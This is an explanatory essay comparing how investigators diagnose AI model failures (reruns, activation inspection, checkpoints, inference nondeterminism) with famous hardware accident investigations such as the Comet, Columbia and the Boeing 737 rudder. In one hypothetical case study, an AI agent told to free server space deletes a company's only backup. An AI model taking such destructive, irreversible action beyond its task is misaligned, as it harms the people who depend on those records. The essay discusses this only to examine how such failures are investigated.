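# Inspecting and Replaying Neural Networks Compared with Investigating Failures of Physical Machines

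## The claim that AI failures are easier to diagnose than hardware failures

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure called training sets without a programmer writing them. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are neural networks. When one of them does something harmful or absurd, people with a copy of the model can run it again on the same input, inspect every number it computes, change any of those numbers and see what happens. Investigators cannot do this with a crashed aircraft. This difference is the basis for the claim that AI failures are easier to diagnose than hardware failures. Critics reply that engineers know what each part of an aircraft is for because they designed it, whereas nobody designed the contents of a trained network.

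Both observations are correct, but how much they imply depends on what the diagnosis is for and on some details of how networks compute.

### How a language model computes

Artificial neural networks are only loosely inspired by the brain, as The Economist's *Artificial brains are helping scientists study the real thing* notes. The basic unit, which researchers also call a neuron, does a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some input numbers x, multiplies each by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f (one common choice replaces negative values with zero):

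a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights, a term that usually includes b, stay the same from one input to the next once training ends. The result a is an activation, an intermediate number that the network computes for a particular input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and it computes new activations for every text.

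The text itself enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, the layers transform these lists while mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer gives a score to every token that could come next. A standard formula then converts the scores s into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose only two candidates matter, "apple" with a score of 2 and "banana" with a score of 1. "Apple" then has a probability of about 73% and "banana" about 27%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. It can also skip the draw and always take the token with the highest score. Replaying a failure is conceivable because everything apart from the draw is arithmetic, so the same weights, tokens and random numbers should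 give the same text.

Many current systems are agents. An agent writes some of its text as commands, which other software runs, and the results come back to the model as more tokens. A transcript is the record of one such run, including its inputs, written reasoning, actions and results.

Training begins with random weights. The training software feeds the network a stretch of text, takes the probability p that the network assigned to the actual next token, and computes an error, typically −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the direction of change in the weights that would reduce the error fastest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights a small step in that direction and repeats the process many times. Later stages of training use the same method with other targets, such as a reward for answers that human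 raters prefer. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Some checkpoints also hold the extra state needed to resume training from that point.

Nobody decides what a given weight is for during this procedure. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the insides of networks, says in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that people cannot directly write a program that classifies images, but they can train a network that becomes one.

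### Fly-fix-fly and the quarrel over iteration

In the method engineers call fly-fix-fly, a team makes a system safer by operating it, waiting for failures and repairing each one. The textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* traces the method to early aviation, where designers built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, flew it until something went wrong, corrected the fault and flew it again. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, counts it among the reasons for the safety of commercial aviation in her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). The method suits airliners because their designs change slowly, so the lessons of one crash still apply to aircraft flying years later.

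Fly-fix-fly, the practice of correcting a design after each accident, worked badly for ballistic missiles. The US Air Force had 71 Atlas F missiles, and four of them blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one silo, the designers had planned the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface. They had not considered that, except in wartime, crews would have to lower the fuelled missile again to drain it. The first time a crew tried, the drive held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped, and the silo was widened from 40 feet across to about 100. The investigations found so many serious deficiencies that the United States retired the whole weapon system rather than pay for the changes. Leveson concludes that fly-fix-fly did reduce repeat accidents with identical causes, but that it cost too much, and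 that with nuclear weapons nobody could accept waiting for the first accident. These programmes gave rise to system safety, whose practitioners look for hazards while the design is still on paper.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have a similar disagreement. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth describes the ordinary engineering loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Wentworth grants that humanity probably survives wherever that loop works on AI, and sees the danger in cases where it fails. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has compared building a safe, very capable AI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to correct after launch. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* similarly objects to alignment proposals that rely on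 designers fixing flaws as they turn up.

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, took the other side in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay against a moratorium on AI development. Belrose argues that nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first try, so safety depends on a good feedback loop in which people can accurately evaluate the system's behaviour, choose a correction and carry it out. If AI improves gradually, there will be many tries. Belrose concedes that a sudden jump in capability would ruin the loop, and thinks almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from that scenario. The essay also argues that access to a network helps developers correct it, giving them far better means of choosing and applying a remedy than anyone has with a misbehaving animal or person.

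### The claim in its strongest form

According to Belrose, observers of a living brain can see very little of what it is doing. EEG and fMRI pick up coarse traces of activity, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. But with artificial networks, "we have full read-write access to their internals", and people can analyse and manipulate them "however we want at essentially no cost". Belrose therefore calls networks "white boxes", though critics dispute the label.

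Later in 2023 Belrose and the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by Byrnes (2023), quotes the passage closest to the subject of diagnosis. In it, Pope and Belrose write that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI in simulated environments, with and without some intervention in its processing. They say that resetting the AI's "memories" each time makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and keeps the AI from adapting to its experimenters, and that psychologists have no comparable method.

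Olah had already given the more detailed inventory in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay that lists six ways in which studying artificial networks is easier than studying brains:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return later to the same neurons, which have not changed in the meantime.
- They have the strength of every connection as well as the wiring diagram.
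- Many artificial neurons share the same weights, so there are fewer distinct ones to study. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in one early visual area of the human brain with roughly 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, a well-known image-recognition network.
- They can construct, from random noise, an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron, which helps to separate what the neuron detects from what merely tends to accompany it.
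- They can switch off neurons or edit connections. In one experiment that Olah cites, researchers blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact.
- Colleagues anywhere can study the identical network, down to the numbered neuron that detects cars.

Olah compares networks with brains throughout, and Belrose also compares them with children and pets. Neither essay argues that a network is easier to investigate than a machine. A machine is much easier to examine than a brain, because its makers can take it apart, consult the drawings and often build another. So the fact that researchers have better access to networks than neuroscientists have to brains is weak evidence that AI failures are easier to diagnose than hardware failures.

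Byrnes compares AI with machines and concludes that AI failures are harder to explain. If an airliner reliably pitched to one side in unusually thin air, Byrnes expects that its designers could find a satisfying explanation quickly. If a language model reliably answers "apple" where one might have expected "banana", Byrnes thinks a satisfying explanation might take decades of work, even though anyone with the model can view all of its billions of weights and activations. The "decades" figure is a guess, and Kaj Sotala, commenting under Byrnes's essay, expected a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than a decade.

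The position Belrose and Pope defended differs from a claim about diagnosis in a second way. Belrose's main example of the value of access is gradient descent, which does not require anyone to know why a network misbehaves. Developers specify what they want more of, and the algorithm computes the change to the weights. In the same comment thread, Belrose says that the case holds "as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization". This claim is about repair, so it could be true even if every failure remained unexplained, and explaining past failures perfectly would not establish it.

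### Four advantages

Put in terms of investigating a failure, these arguments offer four separate advantages over the wreckage of a machine.

An investigator may be able to do an exact rerun, running the same model on the same input and getting the same result bit for bit. This is what Pope and Belrose mean by reproducibility, and it would let anyone observe a single accident as often as they like.

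A flight recorder stores only the quantities chosen in advance, but an investigator can read every activation in a neural network during a run. If a new question comes up later, the investigator can rerun the network and take the measurement that answers it.

The investigator can easily perturb a model by deleting a sentence from the input or altering one activation inside the network, then run it again to see whether the failure still occurs. A wrong guess wastes only some computing time. Many of the interventions Olah lists are of this kind.

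Finally, investigators can use saved checkpoints to examine earlier versions of the same network and look for the point in training at which the fault appeared. Olah's list does not include this. Belrose mentions rolling an AI "back to a previous state", but in the context of interrupting a line of reasoning. Rewinding a run leaves the weights unchanged, whereas loading an earlier checkpoint replaces them.

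All four require someone to have saved the exact input, the model version, any checkpoints the investigator needs and, where sampling matters, the random numbers. They also assume that the weights don't change while the model is in use. Byrnes argues that a future AI that learned continually, as people do, would change slightly whenever it read something new, which would make experiments on it open to question. Belrose replies, under Byrnes's essay, that researchers can let the system learn in different environments and make that part of the experiment. This seems a fair answer for planned tests, but after an accident it helps only if a copy from before the accident exists.

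### Four questions a diagnosis may answer

People who disagree about whether a failure is easy to diagnose often have different questions in mind. In a hypothetical case, a company tells an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the only backup of the company's records.

An investigator may need only minutes to learn what happened, because the transcript contains the command that deleted the files. For the Atlas silo, the corresponding answer is that a fuelled missile fell the last five feet.

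The immediate cause is the input and internal state that produced this particular failure. For example, the folder may have had "old" in its name, and the activations may have represented its contents as disposable. Investigators should not expect to find a broken part, because every multiplication was carried out correctly. Hardware accidents can also happen without a broken part. Leveson (2013) recounts in *An Introduction to System Safety* that when NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, each component worked as specified, and the problem was how the sensors on the landing legs interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines.

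The training cause is whatever in the data, rewards or procedure of training made the model liable to this failure. Training may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks without ever penalizing it for destroying things along the way. In the silo, the corresponding cause was the designers' decision about counterweights, and investigators could recover the reasoning behind it. They can't do the same for the agent, because nobody decided that it should treat old folders as rubbish.

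A repair may prevent one failure from recurring without preventing the whole class of failure. New counterweights would have prevented a second fall of the same kind, but not the hydraulic fault that dropped a 120-ton door in another Atlas accident and killed five people. Similarly, developers could train the agent never to delete a backup and find a month later that it has overwritten a live database. Experience alone is a poor guide to preventing such failures. Before a Titan rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit in 1999, the programme's risk analysis had covered only problems from earlier launches. Leveson reports that it rated the step that failed as low risk because that step had never caused trouble. The satellite cost $800 million and the launcher another $433 million. System safety engineers try to do better by starting from hazards. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents*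 (2026), nobody can usually foresee every accident scenario in a complex system, but a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accidents.

Answering one of these questions may not help answer another. For example, a perfect replay can show what happened without revealing what in training caused it, and gradient descent may remove a behaviour whose cause nobody has found. Each question may also have more than one answer. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) rejects the idea of a root cause and argues that investigators should ask why the whole system of controls, including people and organisations, failed to prevent the loss. In the case of the deleted backup, they would ask who gave the agent permission to delete it and why there was only one backup.

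## How investigators reconstruct the failure of a physical machine

Investigators cannot fly a crashed aircraft again, so they replay its failure on substitutes, such as a sister aircraft, a spare part or a scale model. They can usually run only a few trials. They start with drawings, part specifications and well-understood physics, from which they can work out how the machine should have behaved.

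Investigators recover whatever data the machine recorded and collect the wreckage. They compare both with the design documents, list possible causes and try to rule them out, if necessary by testing similar parts until they fail. They then publish a finding of probable cause, which may be uncertain. The order of these steps varies. In the Comet investigation described below, the decisive test came before searchers found the most important piece of wreckage.

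### What a flight recorder stores

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which quantities, called parameters, an airliner's flight data recorder must store. Early foil recorders stored six. A 1987 rule published in the Federal Register, *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders*, gave airlines seven years to upgrade aircraft with these recorders to 11 parameters, and required 17 on newly built aircraft of older types. The five parameters added to the original six were pitch, roll, acceleration along the fuselage, the thrust of each engine, and the position of either the control column or the surface that pitches the nose up and down. They did not include the position of the rudder, which turns the nose left and right.

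Flight recorders sample slowly compared with a computer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 121* (2025), which covers older recorders, requires heading, airspeed, pitch and roll once a second and vertical acceleration eight times a second. For newer recorders, *Appendix M to Part 121* (2012) requires altitude once a second and requires all the data to agree in time to within one second. A brief movement can therefore fall between two samples, and investigators can't always tell which of two nearly simultaneous changes came first.

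A recorder also misses anything without a sensor, such as the stress at the edge of a window or the position of a part inside a valve. Regulators tend to learn after an accident which measurements they needed. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) followed requests to record more parameters, made after two accidents involving Boeing 737s that both carried recorders.

### The Comet in the water tank

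In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba while climbing through about 27,000 feet, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services and set up a committee with the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which advised the British government on airworthiness.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) lists the possible causes the committee considered. They included vibration of the control surfaces, a severe gust, a fault in the flying controls, a burst window and an engine fire, which the committee thought most likely. The committee also considered metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads, but mainly in the wing. Engineers couldn't tell which cause was responsible,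 so they modified the aircraft to guard against every one they could imagine. Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

The cause was fatigue in the pressurised cabin. De Havilland's designers thought they had ruled this out, because a section of cabin had withstood about 18,000 pressurisations before it cracked, and they expected an aircraft to make only about 10,000 flights.

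After the Naples crash, engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, tested a complete Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. They put it in a tank and filled both tank and cabin with water. They then pumped extra water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of each flight, and bent the wings to imitate gusts. Water hardly compresses, so a burst would be mild and the engineers could repair the cabin and test it again. A cabin full of air would have exploded with the force of a 500-pound bomb, probably destroying the evidence of where the crack began. After 1,830 simulated flights, which brought the total to 3,060, the cabin split at the corner of a window.

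The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. The court accepted that this was consistent with the test, since experience suggested that highly stressed structures built to the same drawings could differ by at least 9 to 1 in the number of loadings they survived. The three Comets differed by a little over 3 to 1. But a single test could not show whether the aircraft in the tank was strong, weak or average. W. Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, noted that if 3,000 flights was average, it was improbable that two aircraft would fail after about 1,000. Tye thought the tank test showed that fatigue was possible, and that fatigue became the most probable cause only if investigators could eliminate everything else. The court adopted this reasoning, though Tye was never entirely satisfied that they had a full explanation.

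The wreckage made the investigators' process of elimination convincing. Naval vessels and fishing boats eventually recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft by weight. The navy used underwater television for such a search for the first time. RAE engineers launched wooden models designed to break where they suspected the real aircraft had broken, and photographed how the pieces fell. A wider search then found a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials. It showed signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole near the corner of one window. Paint marks on the left wing had come from the cabin wall, so the cabin had burst while the wing was still whole.

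A further test ruled out the engines as the cause of the break-up. All four had damage in the same part of the turbine, and one had lost its turbine disc. De Havilland's engine company hung a running engine from a pivot and let it swing. When it swung at nearly 180 degrees a second, the same part broke in the same way. The engineers inferred that the wing had suddenly flipped nose-down with the engines still running, so the break-up had damaged the turbines.

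The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why de Havilland's own fatigue test was so misleading. The company had earlier pressurised the same cabin section to twice the normal working pressure to prove its strength. That overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners, a process called cold-working, and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had received this treatment. The test section survived 16,000 cycles, whereas the FAA puts the fatigue life of the production aircraft at roughly 1,000. British rules have since required fatigue tests on a complete cabin that hasn't been used for strength tests. Copies of a neural network's weights don't have this problem, because an investigator can check that they are identical to the original, bit for bit.

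The engineers had been misled by their design knowledge here, but they could also use it to form an expectation and check it. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch around the window corners, in an alloy that breaks at about 65,000. Measurements on the aircraft in the tank implied about 43,000 at the edge. The court's technical assessors warned against comparing the two figures directly, since de Havilland's was an average over two or three inches of metal, but they still concluded that the peak stress was far higher than the designers had suspected.

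### Columbia's wiring and the foam gun

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, NASA had used a computer model based on Apollo-era data and judged the strike harmless.

NASA organised the possible causes in a fault tree, a diagram with the loss of the shuttle at the top, the events that could have caused it on the next level, and the possible causes of each event below that. Engineers could close a branch if, for example, they found the relevant component intact or transmitted data showed that it had worked until the shuttle lost contact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had closed more than 1,000 items when it published its findings, but expected some to stay open permanently. For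 example, heavy rain had fallen at the launch site. The foam did not tend to absorb water in experiments, but the Board could not entirely rule out that the rain had played a part.

Investigators got much of their evidence about the wing by luck. Columbia was the first shuttle to reach orbit, and it still carried extra instruments from its development. Their recorder held readings from about 721 sensors, according to Spaceflight Now. The recorder was not designed to survive a crash, but searchers found it in Texas in near-perfect condition. Of the 181 sensors in the wings, 55 had failed or become unreliable before launch.

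The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) shows how investigators located the hole in the shuttle's left wing from the surviving evidence. At 270 seconds after the shuttle entered the atmosphere, a strain gauge's readings in that wing began to differ from those on earlier flights, almost six minutes before mission control noticed anything wrong. Between 487 and 497 seconds after entry, all but one of the sensors wired along a particular route failed. These sensors measured different things in different places, so the investigators reasoned that heat had burned through the wiring along that route.

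Engineering drawings, and photographs taken before technicians closed up the wing, showed where the wires ran. Five bundles passed behind panel 8 of the wing's leading edge, the lowest six inches below the others. The remaining sensor failed at 522 seconds. The investigators concluded that hot gas had burned through the upper part of the wing's internal spar and that the hole had then spread downwards. Without the drawings, they would have had little more than the times at which sensors stopped working. They also used known physics to calculate how quickly a 10-inch hole in panel 8 would warm one of the sensors. The result closely matched the recorded temperatures, although the true size of the hole remains unknown.

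The debris, which more than 25,000 people searched for, provided separate evidence. The pieces of panel 8 had unusual layers of once-molten material on their inner surfaces. The first layer contained droplets of metal from the fittings behind the panel and insulation that melts above 3,200°F. Investigators could work out which parts had melted first from the order of the layers.

Investigators still had to find out whether a light piece of foam could break a reinforced carbon panel. Engineers built a replica of the wing's edge and fired foam at it from a gas gun. Panels with a similar flight history were scarce, and each could be used for only one shot, because an impact might leave hidden damage that would distort the next result. The engineers therefore practised on fibreglass panels from Enterprise, the first shuttle. They then fired at a carbon panel that had flown 30 missions as panel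 6 on another shuttle, Discovery. It cracked, but probably not badly enough to let in a destructive amount of hot gas.

For the next test, the engineers used a panel 8 from the shuttle Atlantis that had flown 26 missions, and turned the gun so that a full edge of the foam would strike. Warwick reports that 1.67 pounds of foam, travelling at 777 feet a second, made a hole 16 inches square. Board member Scott Hubbard said the test had established the "direct cause" of the shuttle's loss, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one shot. The engineers could only estimate where the original foam had struck, so they chose an aiming point that would put as much load as possible on the part they were assessing. The test proved that foam could make such a hole, but the conclusion that it did so on Columbia also rests on the launch images, the sensor data and the debris.

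### The Boeing 737 rudder

A fault that appears briefly and leaves no trace is much harder to reconstruct. United Airlines flight 585 crashed near Colorado Springs in March 1991, and USAir flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in September 1994. Both planes were Boeing 737s, and investigators suspected the hydraulic unit that moves the rudder. A valve inside the unit has one sliding part within another. If the outer slide jams away from its central position and the pilot presses a rudder pedal, the inner slide can travel too far. The rudder then swings opposite to the pilot's command, as far as the force of the passing air allows.

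According to Air & Space's *Probable Cause*, Boeing's tests for such valves included moving the valve back and forth five million times, and chilling it to −40°F and injecting hot hydraulic fluid. These tests suggested that the valve could cope with the kind of conditions investigators later suspected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, also ran its own tests. The NTSB report on flight 427 describes tests with metal chips in the valve, air in the fluid and extreme differences in temperature, as well as a demonstration of a jam on the ground. NTSB analysts also simulated the flights on a computer and studied thumps on the cockpit voice recording.

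These tests could show how a jam would work, but not that one had occurred. The NTSB concluded that the slide could jam without leaving obvious physical evidence, so the lack of such evidence on the recovered valve did not rule out a jam. The pilots' union made a similar point in its submission, which AVweb's *USAir 427* summarises.

On 9 June 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517 suddenly yawed and rolled near Richmond, Virginia, but landed safely. Investigators now had a complete aircraft to examine and a crew who could describe how they had used the controls. The NTSB (1996) found that the rudder had most likely moved in the direction opposite to the pilots' command. Investigators could not have compared command and response using only the data on the old 11-parameter list.

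In March 1999, eight years after the Colorado Springs crash, the NTSB concluded that the same kind of reversal had most likely occurred on all three flights. The 737 had by then flown 92 million hours, or about 30 million hours per reversal, so nobody could expect to catch another by watching ordinary flights. The finding remained probable because the NTSB could name several conditions that might have jammed the valve but could not tell which had. Lopez reports that the NTSB, in its main recommendation, asked the FAA to require a "reliably redundant" rudder system on every 737, which would protect an aircraft whatever had caused the jam.

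### Time, effort and open verdicts

The Comet inquiry reported almost 13 months after the Elba crash. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took nearly seven months. Its 13 members, more than 120 staff and about 400 NASA engineers examined over 30,000 documents. The 737 case took far longer, despite ample expertise, because investigators lacked an aircraft that had survived the fault. All three cases are famous partly because they were difficult or important, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary investigation takes or how often one fails.

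These investigations did not establish the cause of every crash. The Naples Comet sank in about 3,300 feet of water, and little of it was recovered. The responsible minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer about the cause (Hansard, 1955). The court found only that the explanation for the Elba crash appeared to fit.

Another Comet had broken up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953. An Indian court blamed either severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls, and the British court saw no sufficient reason to disagree. The FAA still groups the Calcutta crash with those near Elba and Naples in its account of the fatigue problem, while noting that the official cause has always been the storm.

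## Rerunning a model and getting the same result

Unlike the Comet engineers, an investigator with a copy of a model's weights can test the very model that failed. If the software always takes the most probable token, a setting developers call temperature 0, the same prompt should give the same answer every time. It often doesn't, because of the way computers add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

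Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size of the number. Horace He gives a short example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay from an AI company. Here 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 0.1. But 0.1 + 1e20 has 22 digits when written in full, and the format keeps only about 16, so the computer rounds the 0.1 away. Subtracting 1e20 then leaves 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1.

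Most rounding errors are far smaller than this. He also wrote a program that added the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffling their order each time. Their true total is zero, but the program produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A network computes each activation from a sum of this kind, often with thousands of terms. Language models commonly use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so the order of addition can easily change the last digit.

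### How other users' requests change an answer

Most language models run on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. A server handles many users' requests together, in a batch, because this uses the chip much more efficiently. If the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. If the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each long sum into pieces, give them to different cores and add the partial totals. The sum ((a + b) + c) + d then becomes (a + b) + (c + d), which can round differently. The number of people using the server at that moment can therefore change the last digits of each request's activations, even though no information passes between requests.

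Horace He argues that a common explanation for why reruns differ, that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. A GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits every time, and the routines that language models normally use to produce text don't add numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when it runs one request at a time and always takes the most probable token. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found this with Qwen3-8B in *BlockLock*. The variation disappeared when they switched off one of NVIDIA's routines for attention, the step in which a model mixes in information from earlier tokens.

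A tiny numerical change usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token scores well above the others. It matters when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In the Qwen3-8B test, one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, leaving another token with the highest score. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest change bfloat16 can represent for numbers of that size.

The model reads its own output, so once two runs differ by one token, their inputs differ too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two answers to a request were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

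### How often the answers differ

He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different completions. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they gave Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The most common completion appeared only 78 times. If investigators were trying to reproduce that completion from a record, a single rerun would have less than an 8% chance of matching it in full.

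He then replaced the arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. With this change, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, a first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

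Many of the 80 Feynman completions may have differed only in wording, which would rarely matter in an investigation. Other experiments measured substantive changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a change in server load alone altered the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that called for the model to use a software tool, and in two of them the command changed with the make-up of the batch. These rates are low, but an investigator may be studying an agent that issued hundreds of commands, any of which could have been different.

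Different hardware adds further variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With bfloat16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is less than three problems, but the length of the answers also varied by thousands of tokens. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, so an early difference can affect more of the text that follows. The two non-reasoning models varied by less than 2 points on the same test.

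Greater precision removes most of the variation. On a larger set of mathematics problems, Yuan and colleagues found that more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16, but only 2.2% did so in a 32-bit format. The 32-bit format takes about twice the memory and twice the running time. Rerunning a failure at higher precision also changes the arithmetic that produced it, so the original near-tie may resolve differently.

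### Support in serving software

By late 2026 an operator can switch on exact reruns in two widely used open-source programs for running language models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta that users turn on with a single setting. It lists chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, and dozens of models the developers have tested, including several from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight series. An earlier version required NVIDIA's H- or B-series chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which is off by default. Users can also reproduce random sampling in this mode by supplying a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws.

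The modes can fail. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compared two ways of generating the same text. The test failed intermittently on one type of NVIDIA chip, even with batch invariance on.

These modes slow the software enough to give operators a strong reason to leave them off. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang processed 11 simultaneous requests at a combined 931 tokens a second in its normal mode. When one of the 11 needed an exactly repeatable answer, the software ran the whole batch through the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports throughput losses of up to 74%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, so the slowdown depends heavily on the model, the load and the software version.

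Getting the same result on every run may soon take less extra time. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a consistent order, and that results often differ because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of routines in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang.

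Gond and colleagues suggest that operators mostly use exact modes for debugging and verification, not for serving customers, because of the overhead. An accident in ordinary use therefore probably happened with the mode off. Turning it on afterwards makes the reruns agree with one another, but they may all differ from the original. In He's test, for example, the fix reduced 80 versions of the Feynman answer to one, so rerunning the model with the fix would not recover any of the other 79.

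Customers who use a model through a company's servers get weaker promises. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says that OpenAI tries to make outputs repeatable but doesn't guarantee it, and *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, says the setting is being phased out. Cohere, another AI company, says that consecutive requests with the same seed return the same tokens, but that updates to the model may change the result. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that outputs aren't fully repeatable even at temperature 0, and it tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the temperature setting.

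### What an exact rerun requires

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of everything that can affect it:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's code and weights, D the hardware and serving software, T the fixed choices among arithmetic routines, and B the state of the batch. A system is batch-invariant if changing B never changes y. For an exact rerun, someone must therefore have saved:

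- every token the model received, including any hidden instructions that the software added to the user's prompt;
- the exact weights and the code that runs them;
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and the random seed if the software drew tokens at random;
- the version of the serving software, the type and number of chips, and the way the software divided the model among them;
- the settings that determine which arithmetic routines the software uses;
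- if the system was not batch-invariant, the sizes and arrangement of the other requests in every batch, and how much of the prompt the server had already processed and stored.

The last item is the hardest because the batch can change with every token the model generates. Other users' messages matter only in how they affect the grouping of the sums, so an operator could in principle log what is needed without keeping anyone's conversation.

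The first item is also easy to get wrong. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard prompt template for the Llama 3.2 models inserts the date. The model's input therefore changed when tests ran past midnight, and the resulting differences looked like a hardware effect. An investigator who saves only what the user typed would miss this change.

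Different generations of NVIDIA GPU round differently inside their multiplication units, and batch-invariant software does not correct for this, so a rerun normally needs the same type of chip as the original. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that avoid those units. In all seven of their test cases, the routines gave identical bits on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The routines handle most of a model's arithmetic, but not attention. If the approach spreads, investigators will no longer have to find a chip that a company may have scrapped years ago.

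### Recomputation from the recorded tokens

Often an investigator doesn't need the model to generate its answer again, because the transcript already contains it and only the activations are missing. The investigator can recover them by feeding the recorded tokens back through the same weights, a method called recomputation. The random seed doesn't matter here, because the software makes no random choices.

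Small numerical errors do far less damage in recomputation than in an exact rerun. Suppose the original answer said "Queens" and rounding now puts "New York City" slightly ahead. In an exact rerun, the model would continue from "New York City". In recomputation, the software feeds in "Queens" regardless, so the next step starts from the same text as before. Rounding still changes the activations a little, but a changed ranking can't alter the rest of the text. Gond and colleagues found that runs mostly agree for as long as they share the same text, which is some evidence that the result stays close to the original.

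The recomputed numbers are rarely identical to the originals. A model first writes its answer one token at a time, but recomputation normally processes the whole text at once, which groups the additions differently. Xin and colleagues measured the mismatch in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which one program generates answers and another recomputes the probability of each token. With standard software, only between 1.0% and 47.7% of the tokens had exactly the same probability both times. In measurements by He, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such programs, which is zero when their probabilities are identical, stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes.

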